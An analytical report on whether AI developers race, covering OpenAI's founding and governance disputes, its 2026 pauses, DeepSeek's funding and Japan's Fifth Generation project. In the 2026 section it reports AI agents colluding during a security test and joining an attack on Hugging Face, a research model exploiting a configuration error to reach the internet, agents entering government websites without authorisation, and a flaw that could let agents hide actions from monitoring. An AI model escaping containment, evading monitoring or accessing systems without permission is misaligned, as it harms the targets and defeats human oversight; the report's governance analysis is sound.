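Brockman's private diary became the main evidence for Musk's lawyers. In 2017 he asked himself: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports his testimony that his stake in OpenAI was by then worth almost $30 billion. On 6 November 2017 he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He also wrote that if they told Musk they were committed to the nonprofit and converted it three months later, "then it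 was a lie". In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to dismiss the case, and The Next Web quotes her as saying that such entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive".

OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), in which Brockman ranks a well-funded nonprofit as his second choice, ahead of leaving to start something new. OpenAI said the remark about lying was Brockman's reason for refusing to make the commitment Musk wanted, and that nobody ever made it. Brockman said the same in court, according to *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026).

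Both sides chose their extracts to win a lawsuit. The longer extracts make it less likely that Brockman set out to deceive Musk, but they do not explain away his question about $1 billion. Money had also been part of the plan from the beginning. In his first email, Altman promised the staff "startup-like compensation if it works". A month later he tried to keep their wealth from depending on what they built by offering them shares in Y Combinator's start-ups.

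The order of events still suggests that rivalry was the original cause. Altman named Google as the competitor to beat more than two years before Brockman's diary entries, and the founders decided that they needed more computers before they began dividing shares. Personal ambition better explains what they did next, since it may have made a company with shares more attractive than a smaller laboratory funded by donors. Musk's demand for control doesn't fit neatly with either explanation, because he wanted power over the technology as well as a majority of the equity. According to OpenAI, he said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

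No court has yet settled these claims, because the trial was decided on the time limit for suing. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk, who sued in 2024, had waited too long. The judge accepted the finding. The jurors found that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates, which International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) puts between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they never reached the question of whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI's leaders to breach a charitable trust. Musk said that he would appeal.

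### The four signs

OpenAI's spending is the clearest sign that it was racing in these years. The founders based their targets for money, chips and salaries on what Google and Facebook had, and said so to one another. In January 2018 Brockman wanted OpenAI, which had 40 people at the start of 2017, to have 900 by the end of 2020.

The evidence on timing is more mixed. The founders started OpenAI because of Google's lead, and in early 2016 Musk called for "a high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. But he wanted that result to impress potential recruits, and none of the published messages shows OpenAI bringing a release forward to beat a competitor.

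There is no sign that OpenAI shortened its checks either. With GPT-2, it added a precaution that was not normal practice at the time. But OpenAI had few launches to rush because it had no customers, so its good record is only weak evidence of restraint.

The founders had a chance to slow down. Brockman wrote in November 2017 that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for the next year and that more money "wouldn't make us move faster". In December 2018, three months before the capped-profit company, Altman told Musk that OpenAI should have enough for about two years "even with aggressive growth". The charity was not about to run out of money when it turned to investors, and it could have carried on as a smaller laboratory. Its leaders chose to grow because they thought a laboratory far behind Google would have no say in how AGI turned out. The coordination-trap account predicts this refusal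 to slow down. The leaders did not yet answer to any shareholder, though at least one of them had begun to think about what shares might be worth.

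## Whether OpenAI's nonprofit board ever slowed a release

The nonprofit board that took control of OpenAI's new company in 2019 had the legal power to slow the company down. The best evidence that it did so comes from May 2026, when Zico Kolter, the chair of the board's safety committee, testified that the committee had formally asked for delays twice. OpenAI created that committee only in 2024, and the board's record before then consists largely of disputes about what managers had told it.

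### What the board could do and what it knew

The directors could appoint, assess and dismiss the chief executive, so in principle they could have stopped any launch. Microsoft could not overrule them. It had supplied more than 90 per cent of the initial investment, but it had no majority on the board and could veto only certain transactions, according to testimony that Lopatto and Field reported in The Verge's live coverage of Musk's lawsuit.

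The directors could use this power only if they knew what the company was about to release. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto reported that Toner was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things". Toner concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the board oversee the company.

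OpenAI's managers did not consider ChatGPT a major launch because it added a chat window to a kind of model that customers could already use. But Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic's *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (2023) that executives rushed to release it after hearing that Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, was working on a chatbot. If so, a competitor set the timing of OpenAI's most important release, and at least one board member did not know it was coming.

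GPT-4 caused more direct conflict. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. According to Keach Hagey's biography *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told the directors at a meeting in the winter of 2022 that this body had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one.

Microsoft also released a version of GPT-4 in India before the joint body had reviewed it, which worried the directors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the model itself posed no great risk, but she thought the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

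A third dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told colleagues that it did not need one. An expert on nonprofit law, assuming the allegation was true, said that no board could accept such conduct (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The trial did not settle whether the allegation was true.

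Another director, Tasha McCauley, said in video testimony reported by Courthouse News that the board had lacked a "high degree of confidence that we were informed". The directors complained that they could not tell whether there was anything to delay. None of these episodes involved Altman refusing a board order to delay a release.

### Altman's removal and return

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors (Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo) dismissed Altman. They said in a statement, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

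Three days later Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new laboratory. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter in which they threatened to follow them unless the directors resigned, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Sutskever, who by then regretted his vote, signed it too. Within two days OpenAI agreed to bring Altman back, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

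Employees had money at stake because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. Some employees' shares became very valuable. Josh Achiam, who joined as an intern in 2017, has sold more than $10 million of shares and still owns millions of dollars' worth, according to Lopatto and Field. But many also admired Altman or thought the board was reckless to act without explaining itself. It is impossible to tell from a letter that nearly everyone signed how much each motive mattered.

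The profit-motive account explains part of this defeat. The board answered to no shareholders, but it depended on employees who were shareholders, so the nonprofit's control did not keep profit out of the decision. Microsoft's offer fits the coordination-trap account better. Closing the laboratory would not have slowed the research much, because the researchers could have resumed it at Microsoft, a company with ordinary shareholders.

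At least one director seems to have been willing to let OpenAI collapse. In a 2025 deposition, Sutskever recalled that executives warned the company would collapse without Altman, and that Toner replied this could be consistent with the mission. He also said the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put its leaders in charge. The merger would have resembled the help that OpenAI's Charter promises to a careful rival, but the talks ended without a deal.

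After Altman's return, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the previous board dismissed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. WilmerHale found that the previous board had acted within its authority but that Altman's conduct did not require it to remove him.

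The 2026 testimony largely agrees. Toner told the court that a "pattern of behavior" that raised questions about Altman's "honesty and candor" had led to the decision, rather than any single act. Lopatto noted that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had given a similar account. Sutskever had been worried about Altman for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

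The directors therefore did not dismiss Altman for moving too fast, though several of their complaints concerned launches. They wanted information from managers that they could trust, and they could hardly have controlled the pace of releases without it.

### A committee that can delay launches

In May 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board. Its first members included Altman and several executives whose work it would judge. That September OpenAI turned it into a board oversight committee with authority to delay a launch, as Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*. Altman left, and Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. Fortune's *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board* (2024) listed the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman,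 a former general counsel of Sony.

In 2025, Kolter declined to tell a reporter whether the committee had ever held up a release because its proceedings were confidential, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Under oath on 12 May 2026, he said there were two times when "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. He said the committee had also held a model back on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had resisted.

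Kolter's testimony is good evidence that the committee has real power to delay launches. It is much weaker evidence of how much the committee slowed OpenAI, because a three-day wait for a missing test result and a three-month wait would both count as delays. OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee made the two requests. The committee gained its power in September 2024, so both requests probably came in the 20 months before the 2026 hearing.

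OpenAI is known to have postponed one model during those months, an open-weight model due in July 2025. Altman announced the delay, writing "We are not yet sure how long it will take us" (The Decoder, 2025). OpenAI released the model in August. There is no public sign that the committee asked for the delay, though it may have.

### The 2025 agreement

By then OpenAI's investors were pressing it to become a more ordinary company. In late 2024 they invested $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI removed the cap on their profits, according to The Conversation. OpenAI at first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business. It dropped that plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

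Under the agreement of October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of a new public benefit corporation and can remove them. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the main protections:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation and has an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
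- The committee can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair may attend all of the company's board meetings but may not be one of the company's directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

The last rule comes close to outlawing the profit motive, but it doesn't restrict rivalry with other developers. The memorandum also requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, which calls for staying at the cutting edge, as its guide to carrying out the mission. If Google was about to release a better model, a director could refuse to delay OpenAI's and cite the mission as the reason.

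The foundation owns 26 per cent of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 per cent, but a special class of shares lets the foundation choose the company's directors whatever the size of its stake. An article in The Conversation by a scholar of nonprofit accountability argues that the board has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control, which confuses ownership with votes. But the stake, which Not For Private Gain puts at close to $200 billion, gives the foundation its own reason to want OpenAI to win, because the foundation can give away more if the company is worth more.

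The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. For most of the first year, every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of them were overseeing themselves. Two directors who joined in July 2026 sit on both boards and, according to Not For Private Gain, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The agreement allowed a year to find a second director who would serve only the foundation. By October 2026, two of the foundation's 11 directors served only the foundation, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the restructuring.

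The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, but he was describing teams within the company the committee oversees. The committee therefore depends on managers for much of what it knows, as the board did in 2022.

### Pauses and releases in 2026

In July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, found a way to communicate during a security test that should have kept them apart. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said the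 committee would oversee its investigation.

Over the next three months OpenAI made five major decisions about pace.

On 7 August OpenAI said it would slow work on Astra, its next flagship model, because it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's published rules for dangerous models, the Preparedness Framework, required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold.

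OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), uses "we" throughout and mentions neither the board nor the committee. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the company's thinking (Fortune, 2026). Management probably made the decision, but the record is inconclusive.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. It restricted the strongest cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had promised in its Preparedness Framework to provide an update before any model reached the Critical level. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI gave Astra the rating without that update and was improvising the safeguards. The committee had the right to stop the launch, and Kolter's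 testimony suggests that it would normally have done a final review. It is unclear whether it did one for Astra or asked for any of the restrictions.

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". By OpenAI's account, the pause followed an incident on 20 September in which a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Some reports instead connect the pause with OpenAI's disclosure that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause to the company without saying who ordered it.

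**The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.** On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back Astra's successor. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that researchers at the company had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. This account is the strongest sign that management made the decision, although the committee may have approved or even prompted it.

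OpenAI restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. It first had teams of agents try to break out of the strengthened environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times again does not say who made the decision. It also reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

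The committee may have acted even though these accounts don't mention it. Its proceedings are confidential, and its two earlier requests became public only because its chair testified in court during a lawsuit.

### A new director and three dismissals

On 9 September, six days after Astra's launch, Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher who once led safety work at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board and the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He did not think that the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that a developer could improve matters by itself, if necessary by slowing down, but that an acceptable level of risk would require coordination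 within and between countries.

The committee therefore gained a member who takes the case for delay seriously, though he cannot order a delay alone. Christiano asked people to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can apply that standard to the company, but they can hardly apply it to the committee as long as its work is confidential.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before, wrote in October to the committee and two other advisory bodies. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied leaking information to the press and said they had acted within the norms of their jobs. They warned that their abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to stop making models harder to monitor and to keep its promise to give outside evaluators ongoing access.

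The letter gives only the researchers' side of the dispute, but their work bears on the question of pace. Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models' reasoning readable, so that people and monitoring programs could spot misbehaviour. Those who explain racing as a coordination trap recommend this kind of agreement between rivals, and rivals cannot reach one unless their employees can talk to each other. A part-time committee also needs employees who are willing to bring it bad news.

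### Signs of racing under the board

ChatGPT is the clearest case of a rival affecting when OpenAI released a product. If Hao and Warzel are right, OpenAI launched it earlier because of Anthropic, while a nonprofit board was legally in charge. There is no comparable evidence about Astra, which OpenAI slowed before releasing it.

The evidence on safety checks is more mixed. The release in India skipped a review, and the facts about GPT-4 Turbo remain in dispute. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety plan by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also wrote into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Relaxing them for that reason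 would plainly be racing, though OpenAI attached conditions and is not known to have used the clause.

Accounts also conflict over the staff who carry out the checks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to an update to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), but did not dispute that senior staff in other teams had taken over parts of its work. In August, OpenAI expanded its monitoring of models in training. It estimated that the monitoring needed about a fifth as much computing as the work it monitored, which is a large amount for a company trying to move quickly.

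OpenAI's spending continued to grow. The board accepted a restructuring that investors had demanded, and two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. The link between OpenAI's spending and its rivals' is weaker here than in the founders' emails, because by then OpenAI also needed computers to serve its customers.

On the fourth sign, OpenAI's recent conduct counts against racing. It paused twice and shelved a finished model in 2026, and Altman postponed selling shares to the public until 2027, citing safety, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). But the pauses were short, and in August Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner called the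 late-September decision a good one but doubted whether the public could trust any leading company to weigh risks properly with a competitor "breathing down their neck".

These acts of restraint fit poorly with the simplest version of the profit-motive account, because OpenAI slowed down most visibly after it had removed the cap on its investors' profits. But a company preparing to sell shares also had commercial reasons to avoid a repeat of the Hugging Face incident. The nonprofit clearly deserves credit only for the two delays that Kolter described. The company's managers were the ones who publicly explained the larger pauses of 2026.

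## DeepSeek, funded by a hedge fund and without early commercial aims

OpenAI turned to investors after a little over three years as a charity. DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, also went about three years without outside investors, but it was for-profit from the start, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, stood to become very rich if it succeeded. His hedge fund paid for it, so until June 2026 no outside investor could press him for an early return. DeepSeek is therefore evidence of how a laboratory behaves without that pressure, but little evidence of how it would behave without the profit motive.

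### A hedge fund with 10,000 AI chips

High-Flyer, founded in 2015, uses computer models to decide what to trade. By 2021 it managed about 100 billion yuan and had begun building supercomputers for AI research. The first cost about 200 million yuan and held 1,100 graphics processors. The second cost 1 billion yuan and held about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, a number commonly considered the minimum for training a large model from scratch. In *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023), an interview with the journalist Yu Lili, Liang said a few chips would have been enough for investing alone. He compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people who are eager to play.

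High-Flyer decided to buy its chips before ChatGPT existed. But Liang began hiring a team for large models only at the end of 2022, after ChatGPT had become popular, and High-Flyer named the new company DeepSeek in May 2023. The fund was already interested in research, but it seems to have set up a laboratory when it did because of a rival's success.

Liang told Yu that DeepSeek would pursue artificial general intelligence, starting with language models, and leave applications to others. It would share most of its results publicly, so that even the maker of a small app could use large models cheaply. High-Flyer had a research budget for this and could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year.

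Liang had also talked to venture capitalists. They needed to sell their stakes eventually and wanted products released as soon as possible, so he thought a laboratory that put research first would struggle to get their money. DeepSeek's freedom from investors was partly Liang's choice and partly a result of what investors wanted.

By July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was no longer looking for investors. In an interview translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that he had no short-term plans to raise funds and that "money has never been the problem for us". The problem, he said, was the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China. He promised that DeepSeek would never stop publishing its models, arguing that secrecy protects a lead only for a while, and that publishing earns respect and attracts good researchers.

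Liang had a competitive motive, but it was national pride more than money. He complained that Chinese companies had spent 30 years applying other people's inventions, and said that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. A wish for prestige can also make rivals hostile, but a developer that mainly wanted to keep its rivals behind would probably not have published its methods. DeepSeek had less to lose by publishing than a leader would have, though. Liang estimated that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the best foreign ones to get the same result, so his strongest rivals had less to learn from him than he had from them.

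### The price war of 2024

In May 2024 DeepSeek released V2, an open model that cost users about 1 yuan per million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. According to ChinaTalk's translation, that was about one-seventh the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and one-seventieth that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. DeepSeek could charge so little because it had designed V2 to store its record of the preceding text in a compressed form, which took 5 to 13 per cent of the usual memory, and to run only part of its network for each token.

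Zhipu, another Chinese start-up, cut the price of an entry-level model five days later. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then lowered the price of its flagship model to match DeepSeek's, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Liang said this surprised him because the large companies had much higher costs and he had not expected them to sell at a loss. He said DeepSeek had been "doing things at our own pace" and had set its price slightly above its costs.

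His account is self-serving, but the new design explains how DeepSeek could charge so little without a subsidy. If he was telling the truth, DeepSeek was not racing when it cut its prices, but the companies that followed it were, so a laboratory can evidently speed up a race it does not want to join. The price war also shows that profit-driven firms can race without seeking quick returns, since those that sold at a loss gave up money to keep their customers.

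### R1 and the American response

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Reasoning models work through a problem in steps before they answer. Within two weeks, DeepSeek's assistant had overtaken ChatGPT as the top-rated free app in Apple's American store (Fortune, 2025). Share prices fell around the world as investors asked whether American laboratories needed to spend so much. Bloomberg later put the loss at $1 trillion (*DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*, The Straits Times).

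On 27 January Altman wrote on X that it was "invigorating" to have a new competitor and that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". This is the first sign of racing in its plainest form, because the head of a laboratory gave a rival's model as his reason for moving faster. Which releases he moved is less clear. OpenAI launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, on 31 January, but it had said in December that the model would come out around then.

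R1 also put pressure on OpenAI to publish its models. On the day o3-mini launched, Altman told Reddit users that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but added that not all his colleagues agreed. That August, OpenAI released open-weight models, its first open language models since GPT-2. DeepSeek was not the only source of pressure, since Meta had been publishing strong models for two years. In China, Zhipu announced a set of open models in March 2025 while raising more than 1 billion yuan, according to a Reuters report cited in HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*.

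DeepSeek made little money from its sudden fame. In February 2025 it published an analysis that put R1's daily income at $562,027, or about $205 million a year, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. But The Information later reported that DeepSeek's revenue in the first seven months of 2026 was about $70.7 million, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025. DeepSeek therefore took in only about $7 million in 2025, so most of the income in its analysis must have been hypothetical. A company with impatient investors would probably have tried harder to turn its new users into paying customers.

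### Why Liang took outside money

In April 2026 DeepSeek released V4, then the largest open-weight model, which runs on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. DeepSeek later made a 75 per cent discount on the Pro version permanent. The Decoder calculates in *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) that this made V4 Pro about 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for text users send to the model and 35 times cheaper for text it writes.

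In the same month, Liang began to look for investors. Anthropic had just previewed Mythos, a rival model that could find and exploit flaws in software. The preview changed Liang's mind about outside money, according to Yang, Liu and Osawa's *Anthropic’s Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising*, as summarised in The Next Web's *DeepSeek’s $7.4bn raise is one symptom of China’s AI cash surge* (2026).

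The dates fit only loosely. The Information's *DeepSeek’s Potential $10B+ Valuation, LinkedIn’s AI Agent Win* (2026) already discussed the round on 17 April. The Decoder reports that the sum was then at least $300 million, and Liang could have planned a round of that size without Mythos. By mid-June it had grown about 25-fold, to more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Fear of falling behind Anthropic would explain the growth better than it explains the first talks, though the release of V4 must also have attracted investors.

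The terms kept investors from putting much pressure on Liang. He supplied about 20 billion yuan himself, according to The Decoder, citing Reuters. Most of the others had to invest through a partnership that he manages, without votes, and cannot withdraw their money for five years. The exception was a state-backed AI fund that invested directly, kept its votes and was not bound by the five-year rule, according to The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round*, which adds that Reuters could not verify the details. Unlike OpenAI, which capped the profits of its first outside investors, Liang limited his investors' influence but not their profits.

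### The investor-meeting transcript

In July a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors appeared on the Chinese internet. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek’s Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the meeting to 20 May, before the first round closed. Liang has not confirmed the transcript, and Bloomberg could not verify it. His reported anger at the leak suggests that at least part of it is genuine. Bloomberg had separately reported that DeepSeek's managers told investors they would put research ahead of early sales, which is the transcript's main theme.

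The Low Down, a newsletter on Asian technology, translated part of the discussion. In its version, Liang says that each new model should first of all help DeepSeek's staff build the next one faster, which he calls the fastest route to AGI. He doesn't cite a rival as the reason, and wanting to go fast is not the same as racing. But AI that speeds up AI research could be just as dangerous when its developers are motivated by curiosity as when they are racing.

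An investor asked Liang how he would balance research against the demands of the stock market. Liang replied that DeepSeek was close to making a profit and that, if technical progress stopped, selling access to its models would be enough to support a listed company. He said that DeepSeek, unlike AT&T's research laboratory Bell Labs, had to support itself financially, because "in the end we have to survive" and the government would not give him a cent. A month later, a state-backed fund invested in DeepSeek. ChinaTalk reads the remark about the government as reassurance for investors that DeepSeek would manage its money carefully.

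Elsewhere in the transcript, Liang calls keeping his team together the company's one essential interest and says that valuable share options issued around the time of the fundraising had made departures less likely. This gives him a reason to raise money that is unrelated to Mythos, though it still comes from competition. OpenAI's founders faced the same problem in 2015, when they raised salaries to keep researchers from going to DeepMind.

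### The second round

DeepSeek began talks on a second funding round within weeks of closing the first. In mid-July The Information reported a target of 50 billion yuan, while Bloomberg reported a minimum of 10 billion. Liang then stopped the talks. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) attributes the suspension partly to his frustration at seeing his remarks to investors online.

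The pause was brief, and by early October investors had agreed to put in at least 80 billion yuan, Bloomberg reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (the title uses Singapore dollars). Later that month, Bloomberg put the total at about 100 billion yuan, or US$15 billion. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, also reported US$15 billion. The highest figure, 105.5 billion yuan, appears in TMTPost's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*, which cites unnamed foreign media.

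Estimates of the company's value differ mainly because some include the new money. The Wall Street Journal's figure of $74 billion is the value before the round closed. *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady*, in The Standard, cites a matching figure of 500 billion yuan from the mainland press. Adding the new $15 billion gives $89 billion. That is close to Bloomberg's later estimate of $86 billion, reported in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek founder worth US$55 billion after latest fundraising* (2026), and to TMTPost's 615.5 billion yuan, or about $92 billion.

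State-owned investors supplied 27 per cent of the second round, according to TMTPost. By its figures, that bought them just under 5 per cent of the company, in addition to whatever the state-backed fund acquired in June. Liang still held 67.4 per cent after the round, so the state's shares gave it some influence over DeepSeek but not control.

DeepSeek is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. The Wall Street Journal expects the listing early in 2027 and reports that DeepSeek has hired a state-owned investment bank, Citic Securities, as its adviser. A listing would bring in shareholders who could sell whenever results disappointed them. Liang avoided such pressure from investors in 2023 by not taking venture capital, and in June 2026 by locking up his investors' money.

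### Racing before and after June 2026

DeepSeek showed few signs of racing in its first three years. ChatGPT's success influenced when Liang started it, but there is no evidence that a rival's move determined when it released V2 or R1. The hedge fund High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek from its budget and had bought its 10,000 A100s before the AI boom. Even in May 2026, Liang said that his staff rarely worked overtime and spent at least half their time on research they chose themselves. ChinaTalk concluded that he "doesn't sound like he is racing against time".

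Some of this calm was probably involuntary, because export controls limited how many chips DeepSeek could buy. Outsiders do not know how tight the limit was. In 2024 DeepSeek acknowledged having 10,000 A100s, but the chip analyst Dylan Patel guessed that it had access to more than 50,000 newer-generation chips. If he was right, Liang could have moved faster than he let people think. But in the unconfirmed transcript of May 2026, Liang says DeepSeek has the equivalent of only about 20,000 such chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two.

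DeepSeek's safety checks provide little evidence about racing, because Liang is not known to have shortened one to catch a rival. He may not have thought there was much to check. ChinaTalk noted in 2024 that DeepSeek's mission statement did not mention safety and that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting. Since enmity measures how bad a developer considers a rival's win compared with a disaster, a developer that hardly considers disaster can have high enmity even if it bears its rivals little ill will.

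The clearest change in 2026 was in spending. DeepSeek spent 11 billion yuan on computing infrastructure in the first seven months, according to TMTPost, about 23 times its revenue in the same period. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. If Yang and colleagues are right about Mythos, Liang sought the money for this expansion because a rival had moved ahead. But TMTPost gives two other reasons for the size of the second funding round. The price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips had risen from 15 million to about 19 million yuan, and DeepSeek wanted reserves in case the AI boom collapsed.

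DeepSeek has also continued to put pressure on its competitors. When it released V4.1 Flash in September, the share prices of MiniMax and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) fell. The Straits Times describes a widely shared chart with a "DeepSeek death zone", where competitors will struggle unless they offer better performance or lower prices. A profit-driven rival in that zone has to speed up, find a niche or close, whether or not Liang meant to race.

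On this evidence, DeepSeek moved at roughly its own pace, within the limits of its chips, rather than simply racing from the start. The cost of keeping up later led it to seek investors, but did not quite force it to. DeepSeek had just released V4 without any outside money, and Liang was rich enough to put 20 billion yuan into the first round himself. He could have continued with a smaller laboratory, as OpenAI's founders could have in 2018.

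Liang chose to expand before any outside shareholder could demand it. That is evidence against the view that impatient investors drive firms to race, although the three quieter years suggest that DeepSeek moved more slowly without such investors. Liang's own interest in profit could still have been a motive. His fortune more than tripled in 2026, to $55 billion, but he had spent years putting research ahead of revenue, and he may have wanted the computers more than the money.

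## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the state programmes it provoked

Unlike DeepSeek, a government ministry has no owner who stands to get rich. In the early 1980s Japan's trade ministry started a national AI project, and within about three years Britain, the European Community and the United States had large programmes of their own. Supporters usually justified these programmes by saying that Japan had started first.

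### A computer built to reason

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) began a ten-year project to build a "fifth-generation" computer. Earlier generations had differed mainly in their parts, such as vacuum tubes and transistors, but MITI wanted this one to be based on logic programming. In logic programming, the programmer supplies facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them instead of following steps the programmer has listed. For example, given a list of parents and their children and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, it can find every grandparent on the list.

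The new machine would also run many processors in parallel, so that it could follow several lines of reasoning at once. Robert Kahn, who planned the American programme, explained why this was hard (quoted in *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's 2002 history of that programme). Engineers can divide a numerical calculation among processors before it starts, because its steps are regular. But a chain of inferences takes shape only as the machine works, so the machine has to divide the work as it goes.

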